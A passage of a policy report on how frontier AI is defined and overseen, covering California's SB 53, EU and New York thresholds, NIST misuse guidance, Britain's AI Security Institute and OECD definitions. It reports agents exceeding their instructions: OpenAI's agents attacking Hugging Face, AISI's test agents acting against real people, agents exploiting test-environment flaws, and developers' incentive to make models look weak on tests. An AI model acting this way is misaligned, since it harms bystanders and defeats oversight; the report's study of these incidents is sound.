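Training the small model took about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the threshold. Because it is a separate network, the definition gives no clear reason to add the 1.1 × 10^26 operations used to train the larger model. The definition also doesn't mention the compute used to write the training text. At two operations per parameter for each token, writing that text took 2 × 10^25 operations, almost seven times as many as training the small model. Even if officials counted both the writing and the small model's training, the total would be 2.3 × 10^25, less than a quarter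 of the threshold.

The developer wouldn't have to publish a transparency report for the small model. SB 53 encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report serious incidents involving models below the threshold. If a company with no frontier model had trained the small model instead, it would have no duties under the law.

The definition is less clear about companies that fine-tune someone else's open model. If the compute from the original training run counts towards their total, a company that adds a tiny amount of training to a very large open model might be a frontier developer. An article in Lawfare warns that if it doesn't count, application companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI could offer models near the frontier with little oversight. The wording seems to exclude the original compute, because it defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally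 used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. California has no equivalent of the EU's rough rule for this situation, the one-third limit on modifications.

### From binding rules to advice

Earlier versions of the law would have let officials change its scope directly. SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required the Government Operations Agency to update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation, starting by 1 January 2027, according to LegiPlex's bill summary. SB 53 initially gave a similar power to the Attorney General. The 10^26 threshold would have applied only until the Attorney General adopted a replacement, which could have taken effect at the start of 2027 (Bennett 2025, *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*).

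Legislators removed that power in September 2025 and replaced it with the Department's yearly report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while three other business associations would have accepted it with amendments. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, also says that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill.

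The main loss was speed. Most Californian laws take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass, so a change recommended in the first report would normally apply from January 2028, a year later than a regulation could have applied. The legislature also doesn't have to respond to the report.

The Department's instructions also don't require it to report risks from smaller companies to the legislature. The July version barred the Attorney General from covering such companies himself, but if he concluded that they might create a substantial catastrophic risk, he had to report this promptly to the legislature and propose a way to manage it.

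One advantage is that the official who enforces the law no longer decides whom it covers. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents. Under the July version, his office could have been redefining "covered developer" at the same time. Companies also get more warning of a change because a bill has to go through public hearings, and elected politicians remain responsible for the result.

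The Department usually approves and oversees the state's own information technology projects, so it will probably depend heavily on outside advice about frontier models. A binding power to update the definition would not have guaranteed regular updates either. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold, but it was still 10^25 in July 2026.

### What the Department has to weigh

Section 22757.14 requires the Department to consider similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, regulations and guidance, as well as input from interested groups. The Department must also consider whether developers can tell before training or release whether the law will cover them, how complicated it is to find out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

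The final text has a stronger instruction about federal law than the July version. If Congress or a federal agency adopts a definition, the Department has to align its recommendation with that definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow. No federal definition exists yet. Tam notes in *United States*, a November 2026 survey of the rules, that several bipartisan proposals in Congress have yet to become law. If Congress set a threshold of 10^27, the Department would have to recommend that figure or explain why doing so would defeat the purposes of California's law.

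The considerations don't expressly include the laws of other states or of the EU. The Department can still study them as recent developments, but it has no duty to move towards them. It must consider input from groups "including" academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. AI safety organisations and consumer groups are not named, though the word "including" leaves room for them.

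The five considerations don't include how closely a definition tracks danger or how easily a company could evade it, although Arnold and Bernardo had urged the governor's first expert group to add both criteria. This omission favours definitions based on training compute. The Department can partly correct for this because it must also ensure that the definitions reflect the scientific literature.

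### Thresholds in the EU, New York and California

New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* sets out the definitions in the version that the legislature passed in June 2025.

| | EU AI Act | RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25, which creates a presumption of systemic risk | 10^26, if the compute cost more than $100 million | 10^26, whatever it cost |
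| Distilled models | No separate threshold | Covered if made from a frontier model with compute costing more than $5 million | No separate rule |
| Other models below the threshold | The Commission can designate them | Not covered | Not covered |
| Size of the developer | Doesn't affect the classification | More than $100 million spent on compute for frontier models | More than $500 million in revenue for the full duties |

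New York later amended the act to bring it closer to California's, so the cost limits in the table may not be the ones that apply from January. Legislators can still use the June 2025 version as a model for writing a rule on distillation. Unlike SB 53, it also exempts accredited universities when they do academic research.

The larger invented model from the earlier example, at 1.1 × 10^26 operations, is over the compute threshold in all three places. The 2023 white paper on frontier AI regulation put the cost of 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million. At that price, the model cost about $110 million, just enough to meet New York's cost test as well.

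The distilled model is harder to classify. Training it took 3 × 10^24 operations, which is below every compute threshold in the table. But the Commission's guidelines also count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which brings the total to 2.3 × 10^25, more than twice the EU's threshold. Training would have cost about $3 million, too little for New York's distillation clause to apply, but generating the text would have brought the total to about $23 million. SB 53 would not cover the model even if the compute used to generate the text were included.

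### Four candidate definitions

The Department could recommend no change or choose from several alternatives that researchers have proposed. The table compares four of them with the statutory considerations. The 10^27 figure is only an illustration.

| Candidate | Similar rules elsewhere | Support on record | Known before training? | Simple? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher compute threshold, such as 10^27 | Further from the EU and New York | EU-appointed experts wanted the EU's threshold raised, but only to 10^26 | Yes, as an estimate | Yes | Only with access to company or data-centre records |
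| Capability test | Resembles the EU's "high-impact capabilities" | Arnold and Bernardo, as a partner for compute | No | Not until testers agree on methods | Yes, for released models |
| Research spending | Partly resembles New York's spending test | Ball and Ramakrishnan | Usually, from the budget | Only if AI research is easy to define | Yes, if auditors can see the accounts |
| Combination | Overlaps with several | The governor's first expert group | In part | No | In part |

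#### A higher compute threshold

The argument for a higher threshold is that 10^26 operations will soon no longer separate frontier models from others. Crowell & Moring's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* cites a forecast of around 30 models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the yearly review as a response to such "scope creep". If the law is supposed to cover models at the frontier, it is hard to see how 200 models could all be there, and a higher number would be easy to write into the statute.

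But Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, which otherwise praises the law's limited scope, says that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 would take only about 3 × 10^25 by January 2028. A new threshold of 10^27 would then be more than 30 times too high to cover a model trained with that many operations.

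A higher threshold would also help small companies less than its supporters might expect, because those companies already have only the basic duties, which are fairly light for anyone who can afford that much compute.

#### A capability test

A capability test could measure the dangers the law addresses. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by what a model might do: give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. Testers could look for the abilities behind each of these in models of any size. A definition based on such tests would cover a distilled model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but not an old model with a large compute total and modest abilities.

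The Carnegie Endowment (2025) uses DeepSeek to show that a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations may still be risky. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found DeepSeek's latest models far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The example supports testing models, but these tests measured weak safeguards rather than dangerous abilities, so a definition based only on capabilities could still miss the problem.

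The usual objection is that a developer gets the test result only after training. This would have been a serious problem under SB 1047, which imposed duties before training started, but it is less serious under SB 53, where many duties begin at release. However, SB 53's whistleblower protections and rules on internal use matter before release, and a company still training a model might not know whether they applied. Developers would also have a reason to make a model look weak on the one test that decides their legal status.

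#### Research spending

A threshold based on a developer's spending on AI research would implement Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies instead of models. Several duties in SB 53 already concern the company as a whole, including its internal governance, protection of model weights against theft and treatment of whistleblowers. A company can't escape a spending threshold by distilling a model or finding a more efficient way to train one, unless its total spending falls too.

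Measuring spending can also identify a rich developer that has little or no revenue. A start-up might raise $3 billion from investors and spend $1 billion a year on frontier research while having nothing to sell. With no revenue, it wouldn't be a large frontier developer under SB 53, so it would have only the basic duties even if it trained one of the most powerful models in the world.

The hard part is deciding what counts as AI research. A car manufacturer may spend heavily on self-driving software without training any general model, and a cloud company could classify its chips as either research equipment or part of its ordinary business. The Lawfare article suggests a similar approach for companies that build on others' models, which would count cumulative compute but cover only companies with a substantial AI development business, such as Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. The article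 acknowledges that this also creates ambiguities.

Another version appeared in a proposed California ballot measure that the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed in January. The measure would create a commission to regulate "frontier AI companies", defined as companies that do substantial AI research in California and meet certain criteria for scale. Neither version would fully replace SB 53's definitions, because the law requires reports about particular frontier models and would still have to define them even if coverage depended on developers' spending.

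#### A combination

Combining measures can make a law narrower or broader, depending on whether a developer must meet all of them or any one of them. Under SB 53, a company below either the compute or the revenue threshold is exempt from the full duties. If legislators instead covered any developer that met one of several tests, the law could include companies that a single test would miss. For example, they could keep the threshold of 10^26 operations but also cover a developer with high research spending if one of its models passed a capability threshold.

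Such a rule would handle both distillation and the start-up with no revenue. It would also create more borderline cases, and a company might need accountants, engineers and outside testers to find out whether the law applied. A rule with many alternatives could therefore fail the Department's simplicity test even if each alternative were reasonable.

A smaller change seems easier to defend for now. Legislators could keep the 10^26 threshold, add a clause on distilled models based on New York's, and let high research spending substitute for high revenue in the definition of a large frontier developer. This would close two gaps without making a developer's legal status depend on a capability test that specialists still dispute. It would not cover an efficient model that a smaller developer had trained from scratch.

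### The 2026 call for input

Anyone could send the Department their views through an online form, either as an individual or for an organisation. The form had a separate field for each of the three definitions and another for optional comments. The Department promised to review only input that arrived through the form before 1 June 2026. It also offered information sessions on how to take part.

The privacy notice allows but doesn't require the Department to publish every response with the submitter's name, and it tells respondents not to include confidential or proprietary information. No responses appeared to be public by early December 2026. Publication would let outsiders compare each request with the Department's recommendations, which they mostly couldn't do with the comments to the governor's first expert group.

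The first report didn't appear to be public either. The state's register of reports to the legislature listed it as *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* but showed no filing in August 2026. The Department still had until 1 January to submit it.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to implement SB 53, came out in November, too late for the form. It identifies the choice of which companies to cover as one of the decisions that will shape California's approach for years. The Department could still use the report as recent evidence, but it had not promised to read anything that arrived after May.

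Some experts also have other ways to be heard. Michael Chen, who worked on *Trust but Verify*, is now at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports under SB 53. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the governor's first expert group, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has moved to OpenAI. A large developer can therefore employ people who know the arguments behind the definitions very well, while an academic may be able to contribute only through the form.

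### What a useful submission contains

Arnold and Bernardo's April 2025 comments to the governor's first group are a good example for respondents, although they were addressed to a different body. The comments dealt only with scope and definitions. They began with the parts of the draft that Arnold and Bernardo wanted to keep, such as its point that different AI policies need different criteria for inclusion. This is worth copying because the Department can recommend leaving a definition unchanged, so respondents who support the current wording should also give their reasons.

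They then made specific requests and explained what could go wrong without them. A respondent to the Department can go further and suggest statutory wording. For instance, someone worried about distillation could propose expanding the definition of a frontier model to include any foundation model "trained mainly on the outputs of a frontier model, at a compute cost above $5 million". The respondent would also have to say whether that cost includes generating the outputs, since including it could bring a model above the threshold.

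A proposal is easier to judge when it gives examples of who would be covered and who would not, as the Lawfare article does by comparing Google, Microsoft and Airbnb. The examples should also fit the requested change, and DeepSeek did not fit when the trade associations used it to argue against SB 53's revenue threshold. A respondent can avoid this mistake by applying the proposed wording to a few real models, using published compute estimates and stating how uncertain those estimates are.

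The Department will have to assess any proposal against the five considerations, so a good submission includes its own assessment, with the proposal's weaknesses. A supporter of capability tests, for example, should explain what a developer should do before it has a test result. The submission could also include the limits on later updates that Arnold and Bernardo recommended, which might make legislators less nervous about approving the first update.

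Respondents should also disclose their interests, and a company should say whether the change it wants would reduce its own duties. Respondents can publish their comments themselves, as the two lawyers did, without waiting for the Department to release them.

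## Government institutes in the United States and Britain

Researchers can also shape the rules by working for or advising a government body that tests AI models. The United States has a small testing centre inside the Commerce Department, and Britain has the much larger AI Security Institute. Staff at both have tested models before release, but neither body can make binding rules. An executive order meant to give the US centre's testing guidance some legal force lasted less than 15 months.

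### The 2023 order and its temporary threshold

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, defined a dual-use foundation model mainly by its capabilities. The model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Such a model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards.

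The Commerce Department had to make developers of these models report their training plans, their protection against theft and the results of their safety tests. Because officials had no agreed way to measure the dangerous abilities, the order set temporary reporting thresholds that they could apply at once:

- 10^26 operations for any model
- 10^23 operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA
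- a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster with fast connections in a single data centre

A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at full speed, would need 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to train a model at the threshold of 10^26 operations. At a more realistic 40% of peak speed, it would need 29 days. Officials would therefore have known about any cluster that could train a reportable model in about a month or less.

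The Secretary of Commerce was supposed to replace these figures with permanent conditions and update them regularly, after consulting the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Congress had no vote on the updates, and the clause didn't require a public consultation. The threshold could therefore have changed faster than the EU's or California's. However, a specialist's best chance of influencing it would have been to work for one of those departments.

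The order also gave outside experts a less direct way to affect the reports, because developers had to report how their models performed in tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The guidance was voluntary, but companies that followed it would have had to tell the government the results.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but California's law still uses the 10^26 figure. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes a new order that Trump signed in June 2026. The new order calls for a classified process to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model" based on its hacking ability. Companies may then volunteer the model for a government review of up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners.

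The National Security Agency (NSA) leads the work on that process, and NIST is not among the agencies assigned to it. Many researchers have asked for this kind of capability test, but only people with a security clearance can help design it or check whether it works.

### How NIST takes advice

NIST's AI institute began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026, after the president told officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

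Outside experts can advise NIST at several stages. Before drafting, it may publish a request for information, which is a list of open questions. It then publishes drafts for comment, and anyone can reply by email. The public can obtain the comments under the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders have a better chance of tracing a change to its source than they did with the governor's first expert group in California. NIST also holds workshops and runs a consortium of outside organisations, whose task groups discuss particular subjects with its staff.

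### The guidance on misuse risk

The best-documented example is NIST AI 800-1, a guide for developers on preventing people from deliberately using their models to cause harm. The U.S. AI Safety Institute published the first version, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024. It set seven objectives, from anticipating misuse before training to telling the public how the developer manages it.

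Under the guide, a company planning a model that may be good at finding software flaws would first estimate the model's abilities from those of similar existing models. It would then write threat profiles, each naming a possible attacker, such as a criminal gang, and the tasks the attacker would need help with. The company would protect the model from theft, test how well the model does those tasks, and add safeguards before release. After release, it would watch for misuse.

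More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the draft. The next version, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), was much longer. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main changes: three new appendices (on measuring misuse risk, on cyberattacks, and on chemical and biological weapons), advice for companies other than the original developer, adjustments for open models, and more emphasis on marginal risk.

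Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what attackers can already do. If, hypothetically, 10 of every 1,000 would-be attackers could succeed with existing tools and 12 could succeed with a new model, the marginal risk is the extra 2. Measuring risk this way keeps a company from attributing to its model harm that a search engine would have made possible anyway. But if five companies in turn release models that each add 2, the number of successful attackers doubles from 10 to 20, though no single release looks very dangerous compared with the one before. The first draft already recommended that developers compare a model with the attacker's other resources, and the second applied the idea to the whole guide.

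#### Who got what they asked for

Several respondents published their requests. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, wanted NIST to acknowledge how little anyone could yet measure. In its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation asked for four changes, two of which are in the table. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for AI safety rules, pointed out changes that matched its earlier advice in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025).

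| Respondent | Request | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| SIIA | Label practices "aspirational" where technical guidance is lacking | A new footnote accepts that some objectives may be out of reach, and that the practices may only bring a company closer to them |
| Center for Data Innovation | Include a way to report misuse after release | Suggests that users and the public report misuse to the police, incident databases and companies |
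| Center for Data Innovation | Deal with misuse that spreads through systems of several AI agents | Not among the main changes NIST lists |
| Center for AI Policy | More detail on when to do what | Links each objective to stages in a model's development and use |

These changes largely meet the test for collective influence. After receiving the comments, NIST revised the text in the direction they suggested and wrote that outside input had "meaningfully strengthened" the guide. An agency that wants to look open may give such credit generously, but anyone can check the new footnote and the reporting advice in the guide.

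It is harder to show that any one respondent influenced NIST, because NIST thanks the experts as a group. The AI Alliance, an association that promotes open AI, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The second draft does more for open models, so the claim may be right, but it is the Alliance's own account.

#### The threshold that disappeared

In the first draft, a company was to decide what level of misuse risk it considered unacceptable and set a threshold for each threat profile. The second draft replaced this with advice to match each dangerous ability to suitable protections and explain why those protections are adequate. NIST's list of changes omits this one, which may matter more than any of those listed.

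Under the first draft, the company with the hacking model might have decided in advance not to release anything that let one amateur do the work of five professionals. Under the second draft, it would list its safeguards against amateur hackers and argue that they were good enough. It should still plan what to do if they prove inadequate, but it no longer has to write down, before spending money on training, what result would stop the release.

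NIST's first version was not strict either, because each company chose its own thresholds and could revise them as the expected benefits grew. In the same months, however, the EU's Code of Practice moved in the opposite direction by requiring every signatory to define risk tiers. It is unclear who asked NIST for the change. Companies had an obvious interest in it, but a scientist who thought such thresholds were falsely precise could also have requested it.

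#### Where the guide stands

NIST released the second draft of its guidance on managing misuse risk on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order that had asked for such guidance. The comment period still ran until 15 March, and specialists continued to reply, including biosecurity researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025).

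NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version of the guide, and the latest evidence that work on it continues is weak. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), an article updated in March 2026, calls the guide a current initiative, but only as of August 2025. Companies can use the draft as it is, but without the order, no federal rule requires them to report the results.

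### The 2026 work on runaway agents

NIST AI 800-1 covers only deliberate misuse, so it offers little guidance on models that cause harm without being told to. NIST took up that problem at a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the more than 400 participants warned that disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent that can use many connected services. They also noted that investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident, because a model can behave differently under similar conditions.

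On 16 October NIST, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains the document's central term, "control incident". An agent causes one when it takes significant actions that nobody instructed and bypasses the limits its operator set. If an attacker hijacks the agent with hidden instructions, the agencies count its actions as instructed, so those actions are not the main cause of a control incident. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but didn't.

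The attack on Hugging Face was a control incident under this definition. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident more narrowly, and California's legislators could borrow the wording if they decide to widen the law's definition.

Under the practices, companies should expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in their test environments. Before starting or restarting a risky test, a company should assess the danger, and its leaders should be satisfied with the precautions. The company should also be able to stop the agents quickly and bring in outside auditors.

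ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that members of the consortium's Task Group 8, which covers the monitoring and containment of agents, gave feedback on the document. NIST acknowledges this direct expert input, but the suggestions aren't public, so outsiders can't tell what they changed. The group is for organisations that build or test highly capable agents. These organisations know the subject best, and many of them are also companies that would have to follow the practices.

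According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST also wants to revise its main guide to handling computer security incidents, possibly with a separate part for AI that causes harm without any attacker. It will set up a wider community of interest, which may suit researchers whose employers are not in the consortium.

*NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a separate programme, announced in July, that grades models on test data NIST keeps private. Withholding the data matters because a model that has seen the questions in training can score well without the ability the test is supposed to measure. A regulator would need tests of this kind before basing a legal threshold on capability.

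### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up by the government in November 2023, is a directorate of the science ministry staffed by civil servants. One of its stated aims is to shape policy on advanced AI around the world. It offers grants to researchers outside government and has research partnerships with companies such as Google DeepMind.

Recruitment is one of the main successes of Britain's AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with bringing leading technical specialists into government even though companies pay more. They also report that its tests of models before release have found dozens of vulnerabilities. AISI researchers can spend weeks looking for weaknesses in an unreleased model, a level of access that advisers on an EU panel may never have.

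AISI publishes much of what it learns, including a study comparing the hacking abilities of open models with those of the leading closed ones. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This is useful to anyone defining a frontier model, since a dangerous ability may be available in a freely downloadable model within half a year after it appears in a closed one.

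#### A test that lasted one use

AISI's hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, shows how the institute works and why its methods are difficult to turn into law. The test simulates the computer network of a fictional research company. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

AISI gave each model a computer connected to the network, no passwords and the single goal of taking over the research department's Windows systems. There was no planned route for it to find. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

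AISI also gave many reasons to treat the results with caution. It had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and one important Windows protection was disabled. A mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. However, AISI thinks a bigger budget or human help could have improved the models' results.

If a law had used Zero Energy to define a frontier model, officials would have had to decide how much each of these conditions mattered. They would also have needed a new test almost immediately, because regulators can't use a test that the best models always pass to determine which of them is more dangerous. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and that a model solved it on its first use.

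#### Who has adopted its methods

AISI's most widely used method is Inspect, its free software for testing models. A tester specifies the tasks, the tools a model may use and how to score its answers, and others can then run the same test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say several other national institutes and independent testers use it, including some in the United States. If officials in several countries use the same software, they can compare results more easily, and they also adopt AISI's choices about how to run a test.

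There is no comparably clear case of a law or code adopting one of AISI's methods. The EU's Code of Practice requires testers to try as hard as an attacker would to draw out a model's abilities. Government institutes test this way, but so do companies and non-profits, and the Code doesn't attribute the method to anyone. The American draft guide gives similar advice, so the similarity is not evidence that the method came from AISI in particular.

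British officials have acted on AISI's results. When AISI published the Zero Energy findings on 1 December 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to review their risk assessments, but warned them not to treat the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended network. This response was quick by the standards of regulation, but it was advice to potential victims and placed no duty on OpenAI.

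Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a way to give AISI's methods more weight without a law on frontier AI. AISI would help set the requirements for firms that test AI for critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service would certify firms that met them. The government could then buy from certified firms, which would give companies that wanted those contracts a commercial reason to use the methods. Ministers would first have to widen AISI's role.

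### Access that depends on goodwill

AISI can't force a company to hand over a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements. These proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, though British ministers have never confirmed a general loss of access. AISI said that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 when it was released.

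Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced in October that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He concedes in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but says he is confident that testing will continue. A British law could require companies to submit the models they sell in Britain for testing, but it would be much harder to enforce against an American company that kept its model in the United States on the advice of the US government.

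The American institute has also had voluntary agreements, in which OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to provide it with major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements didn't cover every leading developer or require the results to be public.

Access also brings risks. In August 2026 AISI reported that its agents had acted against real people during a hacking test, well outside their task. It had given them internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. AISI paused its most dangerous tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests. It resumed most of the work around 1 October. Having made the same mistake as the companies, AISI may have less authority to criticise them,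 but other testers can learn from the details it published.

### Staff who answer to the government

Political control has done more damage in the United States. In April 2026 the institute's new director, Collin Burns, left after less than a week. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that officials pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST has filled in since then.

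Burns's case could make it harder to bring more specialists into government, since many of them have worked for AI companies. If the administration judges candidates by which company they worked for, a technically strong researcher may reasonably decide that the job isn't worth the risk.

The institute has also stopped publishing its safety reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two former officials who say the White House recently asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear the White House could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and money. The institute's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

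Both predictions could come true. An institute that reports to the White House may be able to get a dangerous model held back with one phone call, which no EU panel can do. But if its findings stay private, outside experts can't check them, and legislators in California or Brussels can't use them. The October practices show that its staff can still publish useful guidance, at least when the administration wants them to. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the institute.

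## International expert bodies: the OECD, the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

AI laws take some of their wording and evidence from international bodies that can't make binding rules. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, wrote a definition of an AI system that the EU adopted almost word for word. The International AI Safety Report summarises research on the risks of advanced AI. A newer United Nations panel does similar work with a wider remit. Their work has legal force only if a legislator or regulator writes it into a rule.

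### How the OECD defined an AI system

In 2018 the OECD's committee on digital policy formed an informal expert group to prepare principles for AI, according to the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024). Of the 55 members the OECD lists, 31 came through national delegations, two worked for the European Commission, and nine represented business, trade unions, civil society or technical organisations. The other 13 were invited experts, including Jack Clark of OpenAI, Verity Harding of DeepMind and Jonathan Frankle of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A Mexican telecommunications regulator, Javier Juárez Mojica, and a Slovenian AI researcher, Marko Grobelnik, ran the subgroup on what AI is.

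According to the OECD's *What is AI?*, its expert group chose to define an "AI system" rather than "AI" because the concept was more tangible and more useful for making policy. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) traces the group's basic idea to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which the group named as its conceptual basis. The textbook describes an agent that perceives its environment, reasons about it and acts on it.

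The group's paper informed the OECD's Recommendation on AI. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the 36 countries then in the OECD and six others adopted it in May 2019. The European Commission started from the OECD's definition of AI when it drafted the AI Act in 2021, and the Council and Parliament each proposed changes. The OECD revised its text in November 2023, a month before negotiators agreed on the Act.

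| Clause | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | AI Act, Article 3(1) | Earlier EU draft with the new idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "Machine-based system" | Same | Same | |
| Objectives | "Human-defined" | "Explicit or implicit" | As in 2023 | Parliament, June 2023 |
| Use of input | Not mentioned | The system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs | As in 2023 | Council, December 2022 |
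| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations or decisions | Adds "content" | As in 2023 | Commission, April 2021 |
| Environment it can influence | "Real or virtual" | "Physical or virtual" | As in 2023 | Parliament, June 2023 |
| Autonomy | "Designed to operate with varying levels" | Systems "vary in their levels" | As in 2019 | |
| Adaptiveness after deployment | Not mentioned | Systems vary in it | Systems "may exhibit" it | None |

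The OECD gave a reason for each change. A chatbot learns some of its objectives by imitating human text and from people's feedback on its answers, so developers don't write all of them into it. "Infers" describes, for example, how an image recogniser passes a photograph's pixels through its network to produce a label. "Content" makes clear that the definition includes systems that generate text or pictures. "Physical" replaced "real" because virtual environments are also real, in the sense that a system can act in them and get responses.

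The clause on adaptiveness covers systems that keep changing after release, such as voice recognition that adjusts to its user. These are harder to regulate because a later change can invalidate a safety check the system passed on release.

The EU's negotiators kept the phrase "operate with varying levels" of autonomy in the AI Act, leaving in the law an ambiguity that the OECD had deliberately removed from its own wording. The OECD had meant that some systems are more autonomous than others, but it worried that the phrase could be read as describing a single system whose autonomy changes over time.

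### Who influenced whom

The textbook meets the three conditions for showing influence on the OECD: it came first, the group's definition followed its ideas, and the group credited it. Russell's part in the 2023 revision is less clear. He wrote the public explanation of the changes, but the member countries approved them, and the explanation doesn't show which ones he proposed.

The OECD's influence on the EU is also well documented. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Lack of AI definition gives lawmakers difficult task*, recital 12 of the AI Act says the definition should be closely aligned with the work of international organisations. But as the table shows, most of the new ideas in the OECD's 2023 revision had already appeared in EU drafts. Sun and colleagues call this a "bidirectional feedback loop". The OECD openly sought to match its definition to the rules being prepared in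 the EU and Japan, and it hurried the revision through before finishing a wider review of its principles. The EU therefore adopted some wording that came from its own drafts and that countries outside the EU had since approved.

### A common definition of systems, but not of models

Sun and colleagues reviewed more than 80 official and policy documents and found that most definitions in standards and regulation derive from the OECD's work. The US standards agency NIST, for example, adapted the OECD's 2019 definition for its general guide to AI risk. This is good evidence that an international body can create a shared vocabulary.

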